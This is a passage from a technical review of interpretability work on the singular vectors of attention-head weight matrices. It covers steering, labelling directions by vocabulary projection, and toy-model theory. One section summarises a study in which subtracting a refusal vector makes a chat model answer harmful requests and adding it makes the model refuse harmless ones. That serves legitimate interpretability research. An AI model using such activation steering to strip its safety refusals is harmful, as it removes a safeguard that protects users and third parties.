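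For later layers, adding β w_k just after the head is equivalent to raising a_k by β / s_k. It helps to calculate this increase before choosing β. In the small example, adding 10 along w_1 is equivalent to raising a_1 by about 3.5. If a_1 never exceeded 1 on real text, this would put the model into a state that the head never produces. A change in behaviour would then show that later layers respond to w_1, but not that the head normally uses w_1.

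Edits to the OV side are also easier to confine to one token than edits to attention weights. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) points out that a head's output is linear in its value vectors, so changing one token's value vector doesn't affect the other tokens' contributions. Changing one attention weight generally does affect them, because raising it lowers other weights. The paper's intervention multiplies a chosen token's value vector by a number. This rescales that token's contribution to every a_k, whereas replacing a single a_k changes the combined contribution of all tokens along one singular direction.

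Ahmad and colleagues encounter the same difference. They fill in counterfactual values for the OV matrix but only scale the singular directions of the QK matrix. They argue that blending scores from two prompts inside one softmax could produce misleading matches between tokens, and that training might then discard a QK direction that the task needs.

### Direct and downstream effects

When a researcher adds β w_k after the last layer, only the final normalisation and the unembedding still act on it. The logits change by β W_U w_k, apart from the normalisation's rescaling, so the vocabulary projection of w_k predicts the effect well. When the same vector is added earlier, it also passes through later layers, which can change its overall effect on the logits. This applies even to heads in the last layer of GPT-2 small, because they write before that layer's MLP.

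Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2025), in *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, measured both effects, though with trained vectors rather than singular vectors. For each layer separately, they used reinforcement learning to find a vector that improves a model's mathematical reasoning when added to that layer's output. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the last layer's vector mainly made "To" more likely as the first word of the answer. Appending "To" to the prompt of the unmodified model gave about three quarters of that improvement. Vectors at other layers worked differently from the last layer's vector but changed the final residual stream in similar ways to one another. Their average changes had a cosine similarity of at least 0.75 between layers, but only about 0.21 with the change caused by the last layer's vector.

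The vector for the second-to-last layer improved accuracy more than the last-layer vector did. To find out why, Sinii and colleagues inserted it at different points in the final layer. When they inserted it after the whole layer, the gain shrank to about that of the last-layer vector. When they inserted it after attention but before the MLP, over half of the gain remained, so the MLP produced much of it. They recovered the rest by adding the vector to the value input of a single head. Adding it to the query or key input of any one head had little effect.

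In Llama 3.1 8B, skipping attention kept about 70% of the gain, and no single head accounted for the rest. A write direction that passes through later layers may likewise have a different effect in another model or when added at another layer.

### How an added vector passes through a head

Suppose a researcher adds a vector v to the residual stream at every position. Keep the attention weights fixed, and treat normalisation as a linear step that one can fold into the OV matrix. Since the weights A_j sum to one, the head's averaged input becomes

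A_1 (x_1 + v) + A_2 (x_2 + v) + … = c + v

and its output becomes

W_OV (c + v) = W_OV c + s_1 (r_1 · v) w_1 + s_2 (r_2 · v) w_2 + … + s_n (r_n · v) w_n

The added terms are the head's usual sum over its singular pairs, with v in place of c. In the small example, v = (1, 1, 1) has a dot product of 1.41 with r_1 and 1 with r_2. The output changes by 2.83 × 1.41 = 4 along w_1 and by 1 along w_2, for a total change of (4, 1, 0). If the researcher adds v only to tokens that receive 30% of the attention, the change is 30% as large. If v is the write direction of an earlier head, the dot products show which of the later head's singular pairs read the earlier head's output.

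Actual normalisation divides each token's vector by its size, and adding v alters that size. Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026), in *What Drives Representation Steering?*, derive the result for RMSNorm, a common variant that doesn't subtract the mean. Let ρ_j be the size of the vector at token j after the addition. With the normalisation gains folded into W_OV, the head's output is

W_OV (A_1 x_1 / ρ_1 + A_2 x_2 / ρ_2 + …) + κ W_OV v, where κ = A_1 / ρ_1 + A_2 / ρ_2 + …

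The factor κ is positive and depends on the prompt, but the direction of W_OV v doesn't. This holds even if attention changes, provided the researcher adds v at every position. But a change in attention affects the first term, and the linear account fails if that effect is large.

Cheng and colleagues measured how large it is for one behaviour, a chat model's refusal of harmful requests. They took the difference between the model's average activations on harmful and harmless instructions, and added or subtracted this vector at one layer during generation. Adding it makes the model refuse harmless requests, and subtracting it makes the model answer harmful ones. To block the vector's influence on attention, they ran the model twice for each generated token. The first run, without the vector, recorded every attention weight, and the second applied the vector but reused the recorded weights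 in every layer. They then did the same for the value vectors.

Freezing the attention weights reduced the steering effect by an average of 8.75% in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, and by 8.83% with Qwen 3 8B included. The reductions ranged from 3% to 15% across the three models and two sets of prompts. Freezing the value vectors reduced the effect by 64% on average. Most of this reduction came from the steering vector passing directly through the OV matrices, the term κ W_OV v, since removing that term alone reduced the effect by 47%. The rest came from changes that the steering vector had already caused in earlier heads and MLPs, which then reached the value vectors.

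Within attention, steering therefore acts mainly through the OV circuit, but this does not hold for the network as a whole. Removing the vector's direct input to the MLPs reduced the steering effect by 45%, nearly as much as removing its direct passage through the OV matrices. These losses overlap, so they don't add up to 100%. The small loss from freezing attention means that the attention pattern from the unsteered run works almost as well as the steered one, though the heads still need some pattern of weights to gather their inputs.

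Passing the vector through the OV matrices also made it easier to interpret. For Gemma, Cheng and colleagues trained a second refusal vector, whose vocabulary projection gave unrelated fragments such as "disambiguazione". The vector W_OV v for one important head had top tokens including "prohibition" and "forbidding". They selected these words from the top 20, which makes both lists look more coherent than they are, but the contrast is still considerable. Refusal vectors found by three different methods had cosine similarities of only 0.10 to 0.42, yet relied on largely the same connections between components. The derivation suggests this may be because a head's OV matrix maps any part of v perpendicular to all its read directions to zero, so quite different vectors can produce similar outputs.

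The study covers one behaviour and one layer per model, and other work has found that attention plays a larger part. *Don't Lose Focus* (2026) reports that steering moves attention away from important tokens, more so as the added vector gets stronger, and that this can harm performance on other tasks. *Shared Weights, Selected Computations* (2026) gives an even clearer counterexample in looped transformers, which apply the same layers several times. In one of these models, full steering gave 251 correct answers out of 256 on a task that requires eight steps through a graph. Copying only the steered attention patterns into an unsteered run gave 248, and copying only the steered values gave none. Steering in that model works almost entirely by changing where the heads attend, so analysing the OV matrices alone would miss the mechanism.

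Where the OV route does dominate, as it does for refusal, the results justify studying OV matrices but not singling out their singular vectors. Cheng and colleagues removed or froze the whole output W_OV v, which is the same whatever basis is used for the head's input. They would have obtained the same losses whether that output came from one singular pair in each head or from small contributions by all of them. A test of the singular vectors would keep only the few largest terms s_k (r_k · v) w_k in each head, check whether steering still worked, and compare the result with keeping equally many terms from another basis of the same subspace.

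## Evidence from the weights: labelling the directions

The quickest way to guess what a singular vector represents is to see which words it lies closest to. Researchers have labelled thousands of singular vectors this way, some by hand and some with a language model as the judge. Franco and colleagues point out that several recent studies assumed, without sound justification, that the singular vectors of attention matrices reveal features. Convincing labels could supply some justification, but only if directions that aren't features seldom get them.

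### How a direction gets its label

Researchers usually label a write direction by vocabulary projection. They sort the tokens by their scores on w_k and read ten or twenty from each end. If most of the tokens at one end have something in common, they use that as the label.

Suppose a model has a three-dimensional residual stream and the unembedding vectors (1, 0, 0) for "fire", (0.9, 0.3, 0) for "flame", (−0.8, 0, 0.2) for "ice" and (0.1, 0, 0.9) for "the". The write direction (1, 0, 0) gives these tokens scores of 1, 0.9, −0.8 and 0.1, so a researcher would label one end "fire" and the other "ice". If s_k is 1 and a_k is 2, the head adds 2 to the logit of "fire" and subtracts 1.6 from the logit of "ice", ignoring normalisation and later layers. If a_k is −2, the head subtracts 2 from the logit of "fire" and adds 1.6 to the logit of "ice".

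A read direction needs different treatment because r_k determines what the head responds to rather than what it promotes. In the first layer, one can compare r_k with the input embeddings, since the head's input there is little more than the embedding of each token and its position. In later layers, the input also contains whatever earlier layers have added from the context, so it is better to run the model on a large body of text, compute r_k · x_j for every token, and read the passages with the highest and lowest values. Unlike the comparison with embeddings, this method requires data. It also does not account for attention, so a token can have a large dot product with r_k but contribute nothing to a_k because the head never attends to it.

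GPT-2 uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding, so projecting r_k onto its vocabulary also compares it with the input embeddings. Pythia models have separate matrices, so projecting a read direction through the unembedding shows which output tokens it resembles, and these may be quite different from the tokens that activate it.

### Millidge and Black's labels for GPT-2

Most later work on labelling builds on Millidge and Black's 2022 post on GPT-2. For each weight matrix, they projected onto the vocabulary the singular vectors with the same dimension as the residual stream, usually the right ones. In an OV matrix, both the left and right singular vectors have that dimension, so it's unclear from this rule which they used. If they multiplied the weights in row-vector order, as is usual for GPT-2, their token lists describe write directions.

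The OV examples come from GPT-2 medium, which has 24 layers of 16 heads. In head 22.10, the token lists were about writing, recordings, newspapers and social media, as if the head dealt with one broad subject and each direction with an aspect of it. Head 22.3 had no overall subject, but its individual directions had clear, unrelated themes such as cold, water, killing and dogs. One direction had fire at one end and ice at the other. Head 22.2 was much harder to interpret. Some of its directions matched punctuation patterns, and others had no visible theme. The list for a head's top singular vector usually contained the most or least frequent tokens.

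Millidge and Black describe about 70–80% of the top 50 singular vectors in later layers as highly interpretable, but their counts cover only the MLP weights. Labelling 50 directions for every OV matrix in GPT-2 medium would have meant 19,200 labels and about 100 hours of work, so they give only examples and impressions for those matrices. They had the impression that OV directions often became less readable after about the 30th. The method had much less success with QK matrices, perhaps because those match tokens by position or grammar more than by meaning.

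They judged the MLP directions by hand and with GPT-3. By hand, they checked 40 directions for each of the 24 MLP input matrices in GPT-2 medium, 960 in all, in about six hours. A direction passed if roughly 70–80% of its top tokens shared a theme, and failed if its list had two clear themes. They also asked GPT-3 to name the theme of each list, used a second prompt to check the answer, and counted a direction only if both agreed. This covered the first 30 directions of the MLP input and output matrices in GPT-2 small, medium and large. The interpretable share rose from about 40–50% in early layers to 80–90% in later ones.

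Hand labelling and GPT-3 labelling gave similar results across layers but differed by rank. When Millidge and Black labelled the directions by hand, the top singular vector was usually unreadable, the middle ones were the clearest, and readability fell again as the singular values shrank. The share of directions that GPT-3 labelled stayed flat over all 30 ranks, which they call a major inconsistency. GPT-3 also tended to invent themes, and its answers changed with the number of positive and negative examples in the prompt. There were no correct labels to check against, and Millidge and Black sometimes preferred GPT-3's label to their own.

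As a control, Millidge and Black applied the method to random Gaussian matrices, and the resulting lists had no themes. They also deleted directions from the weights. On a prompt that strongly suggested "fire", deleting the fire direction of head 22.3 lowered the word's log-probability much more than deleting other directions did, and deleting a direction labelled "ice" raised it. This is encouraging, but head 22.3 is in the second-to-last layer, where projecting a direction onto the vocabulary nearly calculates its effect on the logits. The result therefore mostly confirms that calculation, and does not show that the direction represents fire wherever the model processes that concept. Removing one direction also rarely changed the model's overall behaviour, which they attribute to similar processing in other layers.

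Commenters on the post raised another objection, based on latent semantic analysis, an old technique in information retrieval. This technique counts how often each word occurs in each document and takes the SVD of the resulting table. Its dimensions are often interpretable too, sometimes with opposite meanings at the two ends, even though the table performs no computation on text. The themes in GPT-2's weights might likewise reflect which words tend to occur together. The objection is hard to dismiss because a model's embeddings contain much of this co-occurrence information.

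Another commenter pointed out that the rank of the matrix limits how many features the SVD can find. One of the authors agreed, and suggested that if the network stores similar features close together, a singular vector might be a useful average of them. In that case, a label such as "fire" could be roughly right even if the direction matched none of the model's own features. A third commenter asked what would happen if one deleted all the interpretable directions, or all the uninterpretable ones. The authors hadn't tried this and thought it might do too much damage. The comparison would still show whether the model depends more on the directions that people can read.

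The lists also depend on how one prepares the weights. According to *transformer lens.SVDInterpreter*, the TransformerLens documentation page for a tool that extracts these vectors, numerical instability makes the results differ between devices, and the library's default settings don't reproduce the original post very well. The default folding and centring probably account for some of the difference from the post. If reasonable ways of preparing the weights give different lists, a label describes one version of the decomposition rather than the head itself.

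### Fitting concepts to directions in CLIP

Gentile and colleagues tried to rebuild each direction from words, rather than just list the nearest ones. They worked on the OV matrices in the last four layers of a CLIP image encoder with 24 layers of 16 heads. Together, these matrices have 4,096 singular vector pairs. CLIP maps images and texts into a shared space, so the researchers could compare a write direction with phrases after passing it through the encoder's final normalisation and projection. Images and texts occupy separate regions of that space, so they subtracted the average embedding of each kind to correct for the gap. They call the method data-free, but the average for images comes from a large image dataset.

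The phrases come from ConceptNet, a database with about 1.35 million entries. The algorithm chooses them one at a time, scoring every phrase by how well it matches the part of the direction that the earlier choices have not explained, plus a bonus for resembling those choices. After each choice, it refits non-negative weights for all the chosen phrases. It described one write direction in head 23.8 with "pink red", "red telephone", "red and white factors", "scarlet reds" and "red background". For a direction in head 20.4, it chose "two girls", "two combatants", "comedy duos" and "two credit cards", which have little in common except the number two.

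Gentile and colleagues scored each set of phrases for coherence, using a language model as judge, and for fidelity, the cosine similarity between the original direction and its reconstruction. Taking the nearest phrases gave very coherent sets but poor reconstructions, and using 50 phrases instead of five hardly helped. Choosing phrases for reconstruction alone gave much better fidelity but less coherent sets, even with only five phrases. Their own algorithm fell between the two. Top-token lists are also lists of nearest neighbours, so they too can be coherent because they describe only a narrow part of the direction. The high coherence of Gentile and colleagues' algorithm is not independent evidence, since the algorithm rewards coherence.

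No method reconstructed all the directions perfectly, even with 50 phrases. The researchers suspect that some directions also contain noise or information that has no name. When they replaced the write directions of the last layer with their reconstructions, CLIP's accuracy on four image-classification datasets fell only slightly, so the missing part matters little for those tasks, though it may matter for others.

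Many heads had a common theme, such as colours, materials, locations, people or letters, and colour heads also appeared in CLIP models of other sizes. Some labels mix concepts. In the materials head, 23.0, one write direction is labelled "steel + drink", and its phrases include "stainless iron" and "comforting drink". This direction could be a blend of two features, like "cat plus car".

The colour head, 23.8, shows why a label should describe both ends of a direction. One of its pairs reads "yellow" and writes "blue", and another reads "orange" and writes "purple". The head may turn yellow into blue, or, if blue lies roughly opposite yellow in this space, it may subtract yellow from what it has read. Labels built from phrases with positive weights describe only one end of each direction, so they can't distinguish these two accounts. The sign of r_k · w_k would help decide between them.

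The phrases for the last layer's read directions were also coherent, though their fidelity was slightly lower than for the write directions. Both scores decreased going back from the last layer to layer 20. Gentile and colleagues attribute this partly to ConceptNet, which lacks names for low-level visual properties, and partly to the final projection, which fits the last layer's residual stream best.

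They also fine-tuned the model on flowers, pets and birds, and the write directions changed very little. This eases the worry that further training would mix vectors with similar singular values. But their measure of change weights each direction by its singular value, so it could easily miss mixing among directions with small singular values.

### Editing CLIP by label

The most useful test of these labels is a set of edits. A language model read the phrases for every direction and picked out the directions relevant to a goal, and the researchers changed their singular values. The main test used Waterbirds, a dataset that shows birds against the wrong habitat, so a model that relies on the background misclassifies them. For this dataset, they zeroed the singular values of all directions labelled as background or location. For unsafe content, they zeroed the singular values of strongly related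 directions and set those of moderately related ones to −1, which reverses what the head writes along them. For three other classification tasks, they rescaled every direction according to how closely its phrases matched the task.

| Goal and measure | Unedited | Random edit | Edit chosen by label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore backgrounds: Waterbirds accuracy, overall | 73.5 | 72.0 | 82.7 |
| Ignore backgrounds: Waterbirds accuracy, worst group | 47.9 | 45.1 | 70.6 |
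| Retrieve safe content for an unsafe text | 29.3 | not given | 29.5 |
| Retrieve safe content for an unsafe image | 38.9 | not given | 40.4 |
| Classify flowers | 76.5 | 76.4 | 77.5 |
| Classify aircraft | 36.6 | 36.3 | 36.9 |
| Classify textures | 50.1 | 49.9 | 50.9 |

The Waterbirds result is strong evidence that the labels carry information about what the directions do. Zeroing the labelled singular values raised worst-group accuracy by 22.7 points, while zeroing the same number at random made accuracy slightly worse. The other edits did little. On unsafe queries, Safe-CLIP, which was trained specifically to avoid unsafe content, scored 46.3 and 62.3, far above the edited model, although the edited model did better on safe queries.

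Even the Waterbirds result is weaker evidence about singular vectors than about heads. TextSpan, an earlier method, labels whole heads from their outputs on images, and deleting the heads it associates with backgrounds gave 81.8% accuracy overall and 68.0% for the worst group. Choosing individual directions within heads adds 0.9 and 2.6 points to these figures, so most of the gain comes from finding the right heads. The edit also removes many directions at once, grouped under a broad label. It could succeed even if many of the individual labels were wrong, or if the background information lay in a subspace that the singular vectors divide up arbitrarily.

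### Labels from activating text in Llama

Cho, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels*, labelled directions by the text that activates them. They took the top three singular vector pairs from each OV and QK matrix in all 512 heads of Llama 3.2-1B. Since signs are arbitrary, they treated each vector and its negative as separate candidates, giving 12,288 candidates, half from OV matrices. They computed each candidate's dot product with the model's hidden states over five million tokens of text. A language model then wrote a one-sentence explanation of each candidate from the 16 examples with the highest dot products.

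To score an explanation, the language model used it to predict which of 28 examples activate the direction. Eight do, and the other 20 are random examples that don't. The F1 score combines the share of predicted activations that are correct with the share of real activations that are predicted, with 1 as a perfect score. Cho and colleagues give 0.143 as the score for random prediction. But with eight positives out of 28, tossing a coin for each example would score about 0.36 and calling every example positive would score 0.44, so a middling score is less impressive than the stated baseline suggests.

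The published OV examples are all read directions, and all score well. Two in head 11.25 have labels about Christmas (0.93) and about pumpkin spice and Halloween (0.96). One in head 2.11 responds to phrases that give the start or duration of something (1.00), and one in head 6.29 responds to pronouns and related terms (0.93). The examples from QK matrices range from 0.67 to 1.00. Results across all the candidates are much more mixed, and many candidates score zero. Cho and colleagues suggest that the zero-scoring directions may have abstract functions that this kind of labelling can't describe, but these directions could equally have no single meaning.

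Cho and colleagues do not take high scores as evidence that the directions are meaningful, citing earlier work in which automated labelling produced plausible explanations even for random features. They rely instead on an ablation, which covers only the QK matrix. In head 11.25, one pair of QK singular vectors has labels about festivals on the query side and about months, holidays and seasonal events on the key side. Setting that pair's singular value to zero weakened the attention from a later "pumpkin" to an earlier "Halloween", as expected from the labels. They conclude that the head copies Halloween-related meaning onto "pumpkin". That copying would go through the OV matrix, but they did not ablate any OV direction.

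They also measured how much information each of 800 words carries by how far it shifts the model's answers to 150 questions. Within a head, more informative words tended to have dot products of larger magnitude with the top three OV read directions. These directions may therefore respond in part to a general property of words, as well as to the particular subjects in their labels. However, this comparison doesn't correct for the length of the hidden states, and longer vectors have larger dot products with most directions.

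### A topic is not a function

Even an accurate label may leave out what a head does with its topic. *Tracing Facts or just Copies?* (Campregher, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studied prompts that contradict what a model knows, such as "Redefine: The official language of Australia is Indonesian. The official language of Australia is". The model can either copy the false answer or recall the true one. Earlier studies had identified heads that favour the true answer, but disagreed about whether these heads suppress false statements in particular or copying in general.

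In GPT-2, multiplying these heads' attention to the stated answer by ten raised the number of true answers from 412 to 5,274 out of 10,000. The researchers then replaced the false statement in each prompt with the true one. At the same strength, GPT-2 and Pythia-6.9B both gave the true answer less than 70% of the time. The heads appear to suppress copying whether or not the copied answer is true, because boosting them should have made little difference here if they suppressed only falsehoods.

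Campregher and colleagues also projected the singular vectors of six heads' OV matrices in Pythia-6.9B onto the vocabulary and looked for topics. They give the formula W_O W_V = USV. Taken literally, this makes the vectors in V the read directions, but they would be the write directions if the software multiplied the matrices in row-vector order, as TransformerLens does. Pythia has separate embedding and unembedding matrices, so the meaning of the resulting token lists depends on which directions were projected.

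For some heads, the topics fit the head's behaviour. Head 20.18 strongly favours the true answer when it is a location or a language, and its lists are about locations and languages. Head 15.17 favours the copied answer in general, and its lists contain mostly grammatical tokens. Head 21.7 matters mainly for questions about organisations, but its lists are about food, clothing and hobbies. Head 19.31 has some directions for places in the United States and others with words such as "aluminum", "algae" and "almond", which the researchers describe as organic and inorganic materials. These words all begin with "al", so the list could equally reflect spelling.

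The lists for head 20.18 do not show whether it promotes or suppresses place names. The lists for head 24.5 are mostly about English-speaking Commonwealth countries, yet the head has opposite effects on different questions, favouring the copied answer for those about locations and the true answer for those about languages. Finding a direction's effect therefore requires the sign and size of a_k on actual prompts. Campregher and colleagues intervened on the attention of whole heads and did not test any single direction.

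### Limits of vocabulary projection

The top tokens for a direction can share a theme that accounts for very little of it. In a 768-dimensional stream, the largest dot product between a random direction and 50,000 token vectors of length one would be about 0.15. If 20 fire-related tokens each have a dot product of 0.2 with a write direction, they will take the top 20 places, even though a dot product of 0.2 corresponds to only 4% of the direction's squared length. This assumes that the other token vectors point in random directions and have the same length, which is only roughly true. When Millidge and Black searched for a singular vector using its own top tokens, the cosine similarity was only about 0.5, so the tokens accounted for about a quarter of the vector's squared length. Of these studies, only the CLIP one routinely measures how much of a direction its label covers.

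Different directions can also get the same label because of the geometry of the embeddings. Tokens with related meanings tend to have similar vectors, so when one scores highly on a direction, the others usually do too. In the small example, "fire" and "flame" scored highest on (1, 0, 0) and "ice" scored lowest. The direction (1, 1, 0)/1.41 gives "flame" 0.85, "fire" 0.71, "the" 0.07 and "ice" −0.57. A researcher would give it the same label, although it is 45 degrees away from the first direction. The researcher can't tell from the label alone which of the two, if either, the model uses.

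Random Gaussian matrices are a weak control for the claim that the singular vectors themselves are meaningful. They show that arbitrary directions don't produce coherent lists, but a trained head might write to a subspace in which almost every direction does. A better control would rotate a head's write directions at random within the subspace they span, label the rotated directions in the same way, and compare the two sets of scores. Clearly better scores for the singular vectors would be evidence for the claim, while equal scores would mean that the coherence belongs to the subspace. None of the four studies made this comparison. The random edits to CLIP alter randomly chosen singular values, so they test the labels but not the choice of basis.

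Early layers raise the opposite problem. A direction there can be a feature and still have a meaningless list, because its output passes through many later layers. In GPT-2 medium, Millidge and Black found most MLP directions uninterpretable from about layer 5 down. In CLIP, labels also got worse farther from the output. These trends could mean that early directions have no clear meaning, or only that the method fails to reveal it. Cho and colleagues avoid the problem for read directions by labelling them from activating text, which compares each direction with hidden states from its own layer.

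That approach relies on extreme cases, which is a weakness. The 16 examples behind each explanation come from a scan of five million tokens. An SAE feature is inactive on most text, so its strongest examples may represent it fairly well. A singular vector, by contrast, has some nonzero dot product with nearly every hidden state, and most of its contribution to the head's output may come from moderate values. A direction labelled "Christmas" might respond moderately to family, winter and shopping, and the test could miss this because it compares activating examples only with randomly chosen inactive ones. A stricter test would sample examples from the whole range of a_k, including the attention weights, and check whether the label predicts the value.

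Published examples make labelling seem to work more often than it does. Cho and colleagues show OV scores from 0.93 to 1.00 for three heads out of 512, but their full results include many zeros. Campregher and colleagues chose their six heads for their influence or their unusual pattern across topics, so we can't use their lists to estimate how often labelling works in general. Gentile and colleagues average their scores over all the directions in a layer, which is much more informative than showing only good cases, but they cover only the last four layers of an image encoder.

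## Evidence from theory and toy models: when a singular vector matches a feature

Nobody has an independent list of a language model's features that we could use to check the labels given to singular vectors. In algebra, and in small networks trained on artificial data, the features are known from the start, so we can work out the conditions under which the SVD returns them and check whether training produces those conditions.

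### When the decomposition returns the features

Suppose a head turns certain input features into certain outputs. Let x_1, x_2 and so on now stand for feature directions instead of tokens, and suppose the head responds to x_i by writing y_i with strength g_i. If all these vectors have length one, the OV matrix is

W_OV = g_1 y_1 x_1^T + g_2 y_2 x_2^T + …

This has the same form as the SVD, and it is an SVD if the x_i are mutually perpendicular, the y_i are mutually perpendicular, and the strengths are positive. The read directions are then the input features, the write directions are the outputs, and the singular values are the strengths. This SVD is unique up to signs unless some strengths are equal.

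Now let the two input features have a cosine of d, while the outputs stay perpendicular. The write directions are the eigenvectors of W_OV W_OV^T, which in the coordinates y_1 and y_2 is

[[g_1², d g_1 g_2], [d g_1 g_2, g_2²]]

With strengths of 1 and a cosine of 0.5, the eigenvalues are 1.5 and 0.5, so the singular values are 1.22 and 0.71. The write directions are (y_1 + y_2)/1.41 and (y_1 − y_2)/1.41. Each mixes the two outputs equally and has a cosine of magnitude 0.71 with both. The leading read direction lies halfway between the two input features, 30 degrees from each.

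Suppose a researcher ablates the leading singular pair while only x_1 is present. The intact head writes y_1 + 0.5 y_2, where the unwanted 0.5 y_2 comes from the overlap between the inputs. The ablation subtracts 0.75 y_1 + 0.75 y_2, which leaves 0.25 y_1 − 0.25 y_2. This makes the model's two features look like a single feature that promotes both outputs.

The earlier stability check, which adds noise to the matrix and repeats the decomposition, would not detect this mixing, because a singular vector can be precisely determined and still be a mixture of features. Here the features have equal strengths, but their overlap separates the singular values enough that the noise would barely change either pair of singular vectors.

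The amount of mixing depends on both the overlap and the strengths. The table gives the angle between the write directions and the true outputs.

| Strengths | Input cosine 0.04 | Input cosine 0.1 | Input cosine 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 1 | 1° | 2° | 10° |
| 1.1 and 1 | 11° | 23° | 40° |
| 1.04 and 1 | 23° | 34° | 43° |
| Equal | 45° | 45° | 45° |

A cosine of 0.04 is typical of two random directions in GPT-2 small, and neighbouring singular values in the OV matrix discussed earlier differ by roughly 4%. If feature strengths are spaced that closely, chance overlap is enough to rotate the singular vectors more than 20 degrees away from the features. When one feature is much stronger than the others, its singular vector stays fairly close to it. For two features with strengths 3 and 1 and a cosine of 0.1, the leading read direction is less than 1 degree from its feature. The second read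 direction is about 6 degrees from the weaker feature, because it must be perpendicular to the first.

Overlap on the output side mixes the read directions in the same way, so the SVD separates the associations only if the read directions are perpendicular to each other and the write directions are too. This condition is stricter than the one for two associations to be distinct as weights. In a note in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023* (2023), Chris Olah measures the interference between two terms by multiplying the overlap of their inputs by the overlap of their outputs. In the example this gives 0.5 × 0 = 0, so the terms don't interfere by that measure, but the SVD still mixes them.

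### Many associations in one matrix

There is some theoretical reason to expect trained matrices to be sums of this kind. Bietti, Cabannes and colleagues (2023), in *Birth of a Transformer*, describe weight matrices as associative memories, which store links between input and output vectors. They prove that if one trains a single matrix by gradient descent to predict a token, with the embeddings fixed, the result is

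W = α_0 W_0 + sum over i and j of α_ij v_j u_i^T

where W_0 is the random starting matrix, u_i is the embedding of input token i, v_j is the output vector of token j, and α_ij is the strength of the link. They keep the embeddings random, which makes them nearly perpendicular in a high-dimensional space.

But this sum can link every input to every output. If we ignore W_0 and assume the embeddings are exactly perpendicular, the singular vectors of W are those of the table of α_ij, translated into embeddings. They correspond to single tokens only if each input is linked to one output of its own. If two inputs each promote their own output with strength 1 and the other's with strength 0.5, the singular values are 1.5 and 0.5, and the singular vector pairs are again a sum and a difference of the tokens' embeddings. Latent semantic analysis can mix words in the same way. Such mixing could explain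 why some OV directions have a theme at one end and its opposite at the other, even if the model has no separate feature for either the theme or the contrast.

The random starting matrix also affects whether singular vectors match features. Bietti and colleagues argue that it has little effect on a test of a particular input against a particular output, because its contribution averages out. But the SVD finds the directions with the largest gain among all directions. With their scaling, a large square random matrix has singular values of up to about 2, so weak associations may not appear as separate singular vector pairs.

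A head can also have more associations than singular pairs. The indirect-object dataset used in Franco and Crovella's *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing* (2024) contains 106 names, and the name mover heads can copy almost any name. A name mover has at most 64 singular pairs, so it must represent at least some names as combinations of pairs. More generally, Shi and colleagues state that recovering more than m feature directions requires a decomposition with more than m components.

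A decomposition may still recover the right subspaces. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) analyses toy autoencoders, which compress many features into a few dimensions and then reconstruct them. When the features use up all the available capacity, each one lies within a single eigenspace (a set of directions that share an eigenvalue) of the matrix that summarises the feature geometry. The features in an eigenspace form a tight frame, which means they spread evenly, like three directions 120 degrees apart in a plane. A decomposition could then find the plane correctly, but no two perpendicular vectors in it could match all three features. These autoencoders have no attention heads, so whether OV matrices organise their features this way remains open.

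### Toy models in which the QK vectors align

The algebra shows that alignment needs special conditions. Franco and colleagues asked whether training creates these conditions, but their experiments and theorems cover only the QK matrix. Its left and right singular vectors, u_k and v_k, give directions for the query token and the key token. A feature that causes the head to attend matches one of these vectors if the cosine similarity between them is high.

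Their toy model has an autoencoder and one attention head, trained together. Each token is a sum of randomly chosen features, each with a strength between 0 and 1. The autoencoder has to recover the strengths from the token's vector, which favours features that don't overlap. The head has to reproduce an attention pattern defined by the researchers, who list which query features should attend to which key features, and how strongly.

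With no attention head, 20 features in 10 dimensions form 10 pairs of opposite directions. When Franco and colleagues add a head that must respond to one feature pair, its QK matrix develops a single large singular value, whose left and right singular vectors align with the two features. Those features also become perpendicular to all the others, which share the remaining eight dimensions.

In a larger version, with 100 features in 50 dimensions, the head has to respond to 20 pairs. All 40 features in these pairs align with singular vectors. They also become nearly perpendicular, which leaves about 10 dimensions for the other 60 features. So the model still uses superposition, but moves it to the features that the head ignores.

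Features and singular vectors both move during training as they align. In a run with four pairs, the first left singular vector aligned with the strongest feature at around step 1,500, while the feature barely moved. The next singular vector settled by about step 4,000, and the corresponding feature then shifted abruptly. In Franco and colleagues' explanation, singular vectors align to reduce the attention error, and features become perpendicular to reduce the reconstruction error.

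Alignment also held across changes in the number of features, head size, context length, the relative weight of the two training goals and the random seed. Each feature is present 52% of the time by default, and alignment held when this frequency was lowered to 3.8%. It failed at 2%, because the important pairs occurred together too rarely for the head to learn them. Many features of real text are much rarer than that, though language models also train on far more data.

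The experiments also make the problem easier by giving the feature pairs different target strengths. In the large model these fall from 26 to 7 in steps of one, and the robustness tests use 24, 21, 18 and 15. The SVD needs this separation because with equal targets the singular vectors would not be uniquely determined, even if the features were perpendicular. A harder test would use many pairs with nearly equal strengths.

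Perpendicular features are also harder to fit when many heads share the residual stream. One head in the toy model can have 40 perpendicular features because there are 50 dimensions. In GPT-2 small, each head has 64 read directions, so the 12 heads of a single layer already have 768, as many as the stream has dimensions. Features that matter to heads in different layers can be perpendicular only if many heads use the same ones, or if most heads use far fewer than 64.

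### What the theorems establish

Franco and colleagues also prove results for a single pair of features, x_1 in the query and y_1 in the key. Let Σ_X be the sum of x_i x_i^T over all query features, and Σ_Y the same for key features. After training, the QK matrix has rank one, and its singular vectors are proportional to

Σ_X^-1 x_1 and Σ_Y^-1 y_1

Multiplying by the inverse is called whitening. It turns the vector away from directions that many other features share, so the head responds to x_1 but less to its neighbours. If the features spread evenly in all directions, whitening changes nothing and the singular vectors match the features exactly.

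Franco and colleagues define the desired attention scores with a whitened matrix, then prove that training recovers that matrix and no other. Because the whitening is already in the target, the proof shows less about training than it may seem to. The target is reasonable, though, because the whitened matrix is the least-squares approximation to the ideal, in which the pair x_1 and y_1 scores 1 and all other pairs score 0. That ideal is generally impossible to reach with more features than dimensions.

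Another theorem covers features that are spread slightly unevenly. It measures unevenness by how far the most crowded direction departs from an even spread, so zero means perfectly even. By my calculation, the bound rules out a right angle between the singular vector and the feature only when this number is below about 0.11. Franco and colleagues measured values between 10 and 55 for GPT-2 small, using SAE dictionaries as a stand-in for its features, so the theorem gives no guarantee for that model.

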